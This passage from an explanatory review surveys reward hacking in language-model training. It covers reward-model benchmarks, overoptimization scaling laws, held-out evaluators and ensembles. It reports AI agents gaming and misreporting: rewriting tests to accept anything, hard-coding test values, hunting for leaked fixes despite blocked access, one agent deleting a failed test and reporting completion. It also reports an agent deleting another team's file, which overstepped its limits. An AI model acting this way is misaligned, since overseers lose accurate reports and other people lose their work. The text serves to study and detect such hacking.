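A more controlled way to study fluent hacks is to write a good answer and a bad one that look alike, then see which one a reward model prefers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were only 1% longer on average.

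The researchers tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table shows how often the models preferred the good answer, along with the lowest and highest results among the eight. Random choice would score 50%.

| Flaw in the bad answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 55.1% | 89.9% |
| Missing or reversed reasoning | 66.4% | 89.3% |
| Too much agreement with the user, or missing caveats | 63.3% | 85.7% |
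| Answer to a related but different question | 47.4% | 92.0% |
| Polished writing that hides an error | 71.5% | 88.1% |

Some failures were much more severe than the averages suggest. When the bad answer left out appropriate caveats, the eight reward models preferred the good answer 60% of the time on average, but one did so only 21% of the time and another 40%. In a legal answer, deleting the few words that make up a caveat can turn sound advice into bad advice.

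Larger reward models were not always better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 79.9% of all pairs, compared with 82.8% for a model with 3 billion.

Excessive agreement can also survive a developer's own testing, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

This is matched evidence, since length and structure cannot explain most of the mistakes on the 784 pairs from professional questions. But only those pairs are closely matched in length. The other 419 come from an existing benchmark and include the off-topic answers and the polished but wrong ones.

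The flawed answers may have lower perplexity than the good ones despite their similar length and structure, because GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed answers, while attorneys wrote or edited the good ones. Calculating perplexity and distinct-n for both answers in each pair would be easy and would show whether they differ.

RewardHackBench also tests reward models, not trained policies. If a reward model overrates answers that leave out caveats, a policy can exploit the error, but it will learn to do so only if it produces such answers during training and gets more reward from them than from other changes. The scores therefore don't measure how many policies would learn each hack.

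### Why these hacks look like good writing

All these exploits rely on features that good answers often have, such as detail, confidence, citations of authorities and the requested format. A reward model that learns from examples can learn to reward these features even when the substance is missing. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, whose own attack produced nonsense, likewise describes most earlier reward hacking as exploiting superficial features of language that correlate with high reward.

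These hacks therefore incur only a small KL penalty. Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers to a question already omit an important caveat, and the reward model overrates them. A policy could give only these answers, in the same proportions as before. Each would become 2.5 times as likely, so the KL divergence would be log 2.5, or 0.92 nats for a whole response. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.09 points of reward. Even if just 1% of the original answers omitted the caveat, the KL divergence would be 4.6 nats and the penalty 0.46 points.

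The reference model could have written every answer this policy gives. Perplexity would therefore change little unless answers without the caveat are unusually predictable, and distinct-n would change little unless they are unusually alike. The policy has learned to favor some of its normal answers over others, and surface metrics do not measure whether it favors the right ones.

The experiment with planted flaws suggests that policies find such exploits sooner when the rewarded feature is already relatively common in successful responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking. In the instruction-following runs, the odds ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the policy began to exploit these flaws at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively.

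The three hacked runs on health questions followed the same pattern, probably because training on good responses also reinforces whatever features they happen to share. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, the exploits that policies learn first will tend to be the ones hardest to tell from good writing.

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the errors inside the reward models. These models turn each response into a vector of numbers and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. They calculated the average direction in which the vectors of bad answers differed from those of good ones, using the pairs that fooled a model. They also calculated a direction for general style by comparing long good answers with short ones. The two directions overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40.

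Removing only the style direction from the weights did not help on the flaws that had caused the most errors. The rate at which the models preferred the good answer fell by 0.8 percentage points on average, whereas removing the full direction raised it by 16.7 points. The errors are therefore related to polish and elaboration, but making a reward model ignore style is not enough to fix them.

A stronger judge may have the same weakness. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used to check them. The hacked outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

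## Hacks in tasks with checkable answers

When a question has a known answer, or researchers can run a program on tests that the policy cannot see or change, they can count how often a response earns the reward without being correct. This leaves little dispute about whether a policy got worse. But studies of these hacks rarely report perplexity or distinct-n, so the evidence on whether those metrics would have revealed the problem is again mostly inferred.

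### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 16 sets of yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The reward was a weighted sum of three counts (citations, legal terms and words), each measured relative to the starting model's usual output, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They instructed the model to end every response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

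The table shows results on 320 held-out questions. A response with no answer counts as wrong.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107.1 | 193.4 |

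Accuracy fell by 0.43 because the model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions. That is too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed, since the 95% interval for its accuracy on those questions runs from 49% to 79%.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. They argue that never answering is optimal because the reward function rewards legal-sounding text and doesn't penalize a missing answer. But a long essay would score about the same with or without an answer. The limit of 256 tokens per response probably explains why the model left answers out. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Average length grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses probably hit the limit before they reached the answer line.

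The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a learned habit of not answering from answers cut off by the limit. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle the question. In both cases, the policy raised its reward while giving fewer correct answers.

The reward was also deliberately bad. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking excludes scores that never tracked the true objective, and it may exclude this one, because even before training, responses that scored higher for legal style were slightly less likely to be correct. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a policy is trained on such a reward, but not how often a more sensible reward leads to the same result.

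That style score, which the paper calls the Confidence Theater Score, was meant to measure how much a response looks like a lawyer's work, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.836 to 0.982. But in the published formula, one extra citation raises the score only as much as 1.6 extra words. The average response gained 86 words but only about half a citation and one legal term, so length accounts for about 97% of the change in the total before the formula converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the score mostly measures length and fails as a diagnostic.

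The citation check was also weak. On a smaller set of 84 questions, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed as plausible. A bare case name passed if each party's name had at least three characters. One of the names, "Bowers v. Hardy", looks like a garbled version of the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

The paper reports neither perplexity nor distinct-n. Both tend to fall as responses get longer, so the trained model might have looked more fluent and somewhat less varied. Counting the responses that contain an answer would have revealed the problem immediately.

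### Per-token and per-response KL divergence

Accuracy began to fall early in training, while the logged KL divergence was still tiny. Sahoo and Shenk tested three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run on the 84 questions.

| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

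The paper reports a KL divergence below 0.01 nats but does not state whether this is a total for each response or an average for each token. Without knowing which, readers can't tell whether the policy had hardly moved.

The measured accuracies fit better if the KL divergence is an average per token than if it is a total for the whole response. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). If 0.00725 nats were the total for a whole response, the policy's accuracy at step 45 could differ from the starting model's by at most 6 percentage points. The limit at step 15 would be about 2 points, so accuracy at the two checkpoints could differ by at most about 8 points. The measured drop was 17 points. Chance may explain some of the gap, so this is not proof.

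Multiplying the average of 0.00725 nats per token by the length of a response gives the total for that response. Responses in this experiment could not exceed 256 tokens, so the total was at most about 1.9 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows a difference of up to 96 percentage points, close to the maximum of 100.

A policy that never gives an answer could still have a KL divergence below 0.01 nats per token. On the 320 questions, the starting model left out the answer 10% of the time. By the same calculation as for the missing caveat, a policy that always left it out would have a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats per response. Over 256 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token. For a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.00725 nats per token would total 72.5 nats. A paper that cites a low KL divergence as reassurance should therefore give the unit and the average response length.

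The early drop in accuracy rests on a small sample, with 28 correct responses instead of 42. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 31 points. The responses were also generated with random sampling, and there was only one training run. The final result is much firmer because, of the 320 questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

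### Programs that pass weak tests

A program can pass a set of tests without solving the problem. Suppose a function must report whether a year is a leap year, but the tests check only 2023 and 2024. All three of these lines pass:

- Correct: `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`
- Honest mistake: `return year % 4 == 0`
- Hack: `return year == 2024`

The honest mistake gives the wrong result for 1900, which was not a leap year. The hack gives the right result for only one leap year, 2024. If each word, number and symbol is one token, distinct-2 is 1 for both wrong programs and 0.84 for the correct one, which has to repeat some pairs of tokens. All three are ordinary code, so perplexity is unlikely to single out the hack either.

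A program can pass a flawed checker and fail a secure one because it exploits the flaw or because it is an honest attempt with a bug. A gap between the two checkers' results therefore doesn't prove that the policy hacked its reward. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes training runs on about 750 coding problems, each with a flawed checker and a secure one. Many of the programs that passed only the flawed checker were honest attempts with bugs.

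Khalifa and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 Nano to separate the two. They trained models on the number puzzle with editable tests, then gave them HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They had GPT-5 Nano check for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed results. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, it flagged 4% from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before this training and 41% after. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. GPT-5 Nano gave many false alarms in the RH-Detect benchmark, but the low flag rates before training suggest that false alarms do not explain most of the increase.

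The hacks in the number puzzle were small edits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that it accepted anything. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked about 60% by changing the target number to one it could reach.

Changing one number usually affects perplexity even less than the five altered tokens did in the earlier example. In a 200-token response, it alters at most two of the 199 two-token sequences, so distinct-2 moves by no more than about 1%. Writing 17 × 24 = 418 instead of 408 in a long mathematical solution would have a similarly small effect, but the result would be wrong.

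The main results of the number-puzzle experiments include neither fluency nor diversity scores, so these must be inferred here too. The inference is stronger than for a legal or medical essay because it rests on the size of the edit, not on an impression that the text reads well. The metrics might still detect that the 7-billion-parameter model makes the same edit every time, but honest solutions to these puzzles also reproduce nearly the same two files, so diversity scores would be low either way.

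An answer key guards against reward hacking only in the part of the response it checks. The math model that padded its GSM8K solutions with unrelated problems still gave correct final answers.

### Answers taken from a leaked key

A policy can also look up the answer instead of working it out. The US standards agency NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) solves a test using information it was not supposed to have. Coding tests are prone to this because test developers often build them from real software projects. They rewind a project to just before someone fixed a bug and ask the agent to write the fix. If the rewound copy still contains the later history, the agent can find the original fix there.

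In this case, neither a secure test nor any statistic computed from the final code can reveal the hack. The copied fix is correct, so it passes the test. If another agent writes the identical fix unaided, perplexity, distinct-n and every other measure of the text must give both fixes the same score. Telling them apart requires examining how each agent reached its answer, for example by reading its commands or, as some researchers do, by measuring how much reasoning it needed.

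*Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) recorded such commands on 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Nine models attempted each task three times. Nearly every model searched for an existing answer, although Gui had removed the later history and blocked network access so that there was none to find. Some looked for later versions in the project's history, some searched deleted records in its internal storage, and some searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code.

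In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and that the fix might still be in the copy. It searched the history, tried the network and looked for cached source code, then gave up and settled on its own plan. Someone who saw only that plan could not tell that the model had searched for the fix.

Only two tasks drew no attempts, and both were simple: correcting a malformed email address and adding a file type. Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts on any task, apart from listing installed software while fixing a build failure, which Gui counts as normal work. These results count attempts, not successful hacks. They also depend on which searches are judged legitimate, since programmers often look through a project's history.

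### How often models cheat in evaluations

Cheating rates in 2026 vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

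Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker also counts other behavior as cheating, besides passing a test without solving the problem. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

Other studies count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable:

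- Successful attempts: Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating, such as looking up published solutions, was involved in 37.1% of passes. Without those passes, the average success rate drops from 41.5% to 26.1%.
- Agents: Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated.
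- Real work sessions: Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete.

The figure for real sessions covers false reports of success, which may be unrelated to a reward. But it suggests that high rates on difficult tests do not carry over directly to everyday use.

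Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In the cybersecurity study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Vaid found that what agents had recently seen also had a large effect. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

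### Cheating does not identify its cause

A model that cheats in an evaluation may have learned to do so from a flawed training reward, but it could also have copied the behavior from examples or responded to something in the prompt. The cheating alone does not show whether a reward was responsible, or which one. *EvalSafetyGap* argues more generally that symptoms are not enough to identify the mechanism behind them.

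Gui believes that models learned to search for leaked fixes in training environments that contained them. This is plausible, particularly since all the models had the same tools and instructions but behaved differently. However, the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suspects that training methods play a large part. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, but more capable models did not consistently try more often. This is evidence against capability as the main explanation, though it does not show which part of training is responsible.

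To support a claim about one fine-tuning run, it is most useful to compare the model before and after that run, on the same tasks and with the same instructions. To find the cause, researchers also have to change one part of the training at a time. Khalifa and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by removing the few hacked examples from the data for the first stage of fine-tuning, then repeating the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the share of puzzles solved correctly reached about 78%. The reward had the same flaw in both runs, so the hacked examples caused the difference.

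## Scoring the model with a held-out reward model

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, but developers can score the policy's answers with a held-out reward model, which is one that isn't used in training. If the policy has improved, the held-out score should rise along with the proxy reward. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the proxy, the held-out score should stall or fall, unless the held-out model makes the same error.

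The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, choose the evaluator and a fixed set of prompts that training will not use.
2. At regular intervals, sample responses to these prompts with unchanged settings, and score them with both reward models.
3. Put the scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the starting policy and dividing by its standard deviation. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so raw scores are not comparable.
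4. Plot both scores over training and look for the point where the proxy keeps rising and the held-out score does not.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) scores the model with a held-out reward model on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps.

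The size of the gap between the two scores means little, since one judge may be more lenient. *Rubric Dropout* therefore looks only at whether the curves diverge, because a fixed bias cannot make one fall while the other rises. But a bias that depends on the text can make them diverge. For example, if the held-out judge gives long answers lower scores and the policy learns to write them, the held-out score may fall even though the answers are no worse.

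A widening gap does not prove overoptimization either. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise. Choosing high-scoring responses then partly selects for positive noise. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)] points. With equal variances, that is half a point, so the gap grows while the policy improves. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must have some other flaw, such as rewarding length, which may track quality in ordinary answers but not in very long ones.

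### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold reward model scored pairs of responses and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

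They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy in two ways: PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but still changes the distribution of responses, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, that is 5.9 nats.

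With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two simple curves fit the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Broadly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

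Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

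For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a gain of b × d at the peak. The gain returns to zero at e times this distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20.1 nats. The gain there is 0.4 × 4.48, or 1.79 standard deviations of gold reward.

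| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 60 | 1.40 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

A policy at 60 nats is overoptimized because it was better at 20 nats. But it is still better than the starting model, so it would not count as hacked under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the decline.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. This means choosing from about 1,400 responses.

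### What the KL divergence does not show

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later used a similar set-up with open models. A KL penalty of 0.2 prevented overoptimization of a single proxy but considerably reduced final performance. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since keeping a policy near its starting point also prevents some real gains.

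Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL divergence. A lower KL divergence than PPO's therefore isn't reliable evidence that a new method is less prone to hacking.

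A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, and both models are weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

### How later work revises the curves

The 2022 formulas do not specify how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

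√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. More KL helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and the policy risks overoptimization.

Increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so the useful KL budget roughly doubles and the maximum gain rises by about 41%. A KL limit that was safe in one paper may therefore be too loose for a reward model trained on less data.

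Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Tests with the larger proxies and noise-free labels favored the square root. The researchers also used reweighting that approximates KL-penalized training, but did not train any policies with reinforcement learning.

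*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the proxy and gold curves to a single number, the area between them divided by the area under the gold curve. On mathematics problems, where accuracy can serve as the true objective, this number predicted how well policies performed after PPO, with r² above 0.7. Scores on existing reward-model benchmarks were much poorer predictors, so a high benchmark ranking is weak evidence that a reward model can be trusted as an evaluator.

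Best-of-n experiments also need to guard against gains that come only from noise in the judge's scores. Suppose four responses are equally good, but the judge's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the four scores will be about 1.03 above the true value on average, so reporting it would show a gain of about one standard deviation even though the selected response is no better than the others.

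*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) removes this error by never using the same score for selection and evaluation. If a judge scores each response three times, the method uses two of the scores to pick the winner and the third to measure its quality. It repeats this with each score held out in turn and averages the results. In the worst case, the estimate is noisier. Scoring the winner once more is an alternative that takes less compute.

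Developers who pick the checkpoint with the highest held-out score should take the same precaution and score that checkpoint again on fresh responses. None of this helps if the judge consistently prefers the wrong answers, because the new scores will contain the same mistake.

### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers defined the gold model's scores as the truth, so those scores could not be wrong. The results show that overoptimization occurs, but not how often an ordinary held-out reward model would detect it. The detection rate depends on whether that model's errors overlap with the proxy's.

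Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this overlap in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of training text. They turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. For each task and size, the resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data.

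The reward models' scores differed much more on responses that optimization had selected. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, models from the same pretraining run scored its choices much higher than models from other runs did. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs disagreed more than half the time. An evaluator that shares a pretraining run with the proxy can therefore give a high score to a response that an evaluator from another run would score lower.

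Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that evaluators trained on the same preference data as the proxy reward models can also hide reward hacking, because they can overestimate performance. They evaluated policies with a larger T5 model trained on that data and with PaLM-2-Large, a Google model that had not seen it. The PaLM-2-Large evaluation showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies drifted further from their starting point.

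Splitting the preference data is only a partial solution. HH-RLHF trained a reward model on each half of its data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy drifted. Both reward models were built on language models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the hacking.

### Ensembles of reward models

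Developers can also use several reward models during training, in the hope that their errors cancel out. How far this works depends on how independent the errors are. If m models have errors with the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average error is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Five models cut the variance by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 40% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, no number of models can cut it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also distinguishes between independent errors, which an ensemble can remove, and shared errors, which it can't.

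Coste and colleagues scored each response with five proxies that shared their pretraining and preference data but had different random seeds. They used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, neither rule led to overoptimization, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, both rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. Using a plain average still led to overoptimization under best-of-n when the labels were noisy.

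The T5 experiments used preferences from real people and led to a more cautious conclusion. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, choosing among responses with a single reward model gave an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. An ensemble of reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. All three win rates were measured with the larger T5 evaluator.

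Yet the ensembles did not prevent several hacks, because every member rewarded them. In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. Another reward model of the same kind would probably also have scored these outputs highly, but simple counts of lists, characters and digits showed the changes.

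### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, instead of combining several reward models. The 2022 formula roughly predicts the benefit. If k rounds of training cover the same total distance d as a single round, and a and b stay constant, the gold reward is b × d × log k higher. The second round therefore adds 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd.

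Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing returns over four rounds of training in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every version. The most reliable approach was to train the reward model on the data from all rounds and restart the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

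They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most in training. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round. A held-out check should therefore include a separate comparison of the top-scoring responses. An evaluator that labels data for the next round is no longer held out, so developers who retrain this way need another evaluator.

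### The rent-seeking experiments

In economics, rent-seeking means gaining income without creating value. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They measure the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match:

1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.18, this share is 0.41.

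The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models from both families, with a light KL penalty. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, which had also labeled the proxies' training data. In all four combinations of policy and proxy family, the gold reward leveled off while the proxy reward kept rising, and the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

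The researchers then asked the policies factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The table shows the unmatched share of the proxy gain and the results of these tests.

| Policy | Proxy | Unmatched gain | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
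| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, so its policies made them up. The Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. In the worst case, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, although the average gold reward on ordinary prompts had leveled off rather than fallen. A held-out reward model can therefore miss a severe failure if the evaluation prompts do not trigger it.

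A proxy from the policy's own family scored the policy's responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other proxies did, but this did not make it easier to exploit. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the unmatched share was almost the same for related and unrelated pairs (difference 0.002, 95% interval −0.100 to 0.101). The amount of preference data had a much larger effect. In best-of-64 sampling, the average unmatched share fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 with 80,000.

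The rent-seeking experiments compared policies with the proxies that trained them, while the T5 experiments compared proxies with evaluators, so their results do not contradict each other. The relationship between proxy and evaluator matters more for a held-out check.

Wang, Du and colleagues also trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the two scores from a Qwen and a Llama proxy. Outside judges preferred its responses to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone. Its responses also grew to an average of 728 tokens. This may be because both proxies reward length, in which case taking the lower score would not remove the incentive to pad.

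### Choosing an independent evaluator

The evaluator should differ from the training reward in its pretraining, preference data and instructions. In the *SAGA* project, for example, the second parser learned from different data. Mahmoud and colleagues found that three frontier models from different companies still preferred the hacked medical model when given the training rubric, but changed their verdict without it.

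Choosing a held-out judge from a different vendor doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of the training judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture tend to make the same errors, but so do accurate models in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. A stronger held-out judge may therefore make fewer errors than a weak one but share a larger proportion of them with a strong training judge.

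Agreement between the proxy and a held-out reward model is weak evidence if they share errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of policies are hacked and that any evaluator approves 90% of sound ones. If an unrelated evaluator approves 20% of hacked policies, its approval lowers the chance of a hack from 30% to about 9%. If a related evaluator shares many of the proxy's errors and approves 80% of hacked policies, its approval lowers the chance only to about 28%. Asking both models more questions may not reveal the problem either, because errors that are shared and consistent produce no contradictions, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

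An independent evaluator also has to be accurate to be useful. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with their panel of three frontier models, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria. It accepted something the panel rejected in 37% of all judgments, and rejected something the panel accepted in only 1%. An evaluator this lenient could keep approving the policy's outputs as they got worse.

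Developers should test the held-out reward model on responses whose quality they already know. Kim and colleagues found that such tests are more informative when good and bad responses have similar lengths and styles, come from many models, and appear in sets instead of single pairs. Some of the responses should come from the current version of the fine-tuned model, since a reward model that was accurate on the starting model's text may be inaccurate on text from later in training.

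Finally, the held-out reward model has to be kept separate from training. Wang, Du and colleagues tested a training method that replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random share of responses and added a penalty for unearned reward. For those runs, they no longer treated the gold reward as a neutral measure and used judges from another model family instead. Developers who repeatedly adjust their settings to raise the held-out score are also optimizing against it, though less intensively.

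### Compared with fluency and diversity metrics

A held-out reward model scores the response together with the prompt, so it can give a low score to a fluent answer that is wrong or off-topic. Perplexity and distinct-n cannot do this, nor can they locate the peak in gold reward. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, suppose each response has 200 tokens. The policy gets better as the KL divergence rises from 5 to 20 nats (0.025 to 0.10 nats per token) and worse as it rises from 20 to 60 nats (0.10 to 0.30 nats per token). Reference-scored perplexity may rise over both ranges, or stay level over both if falling entropy offsets the drift.

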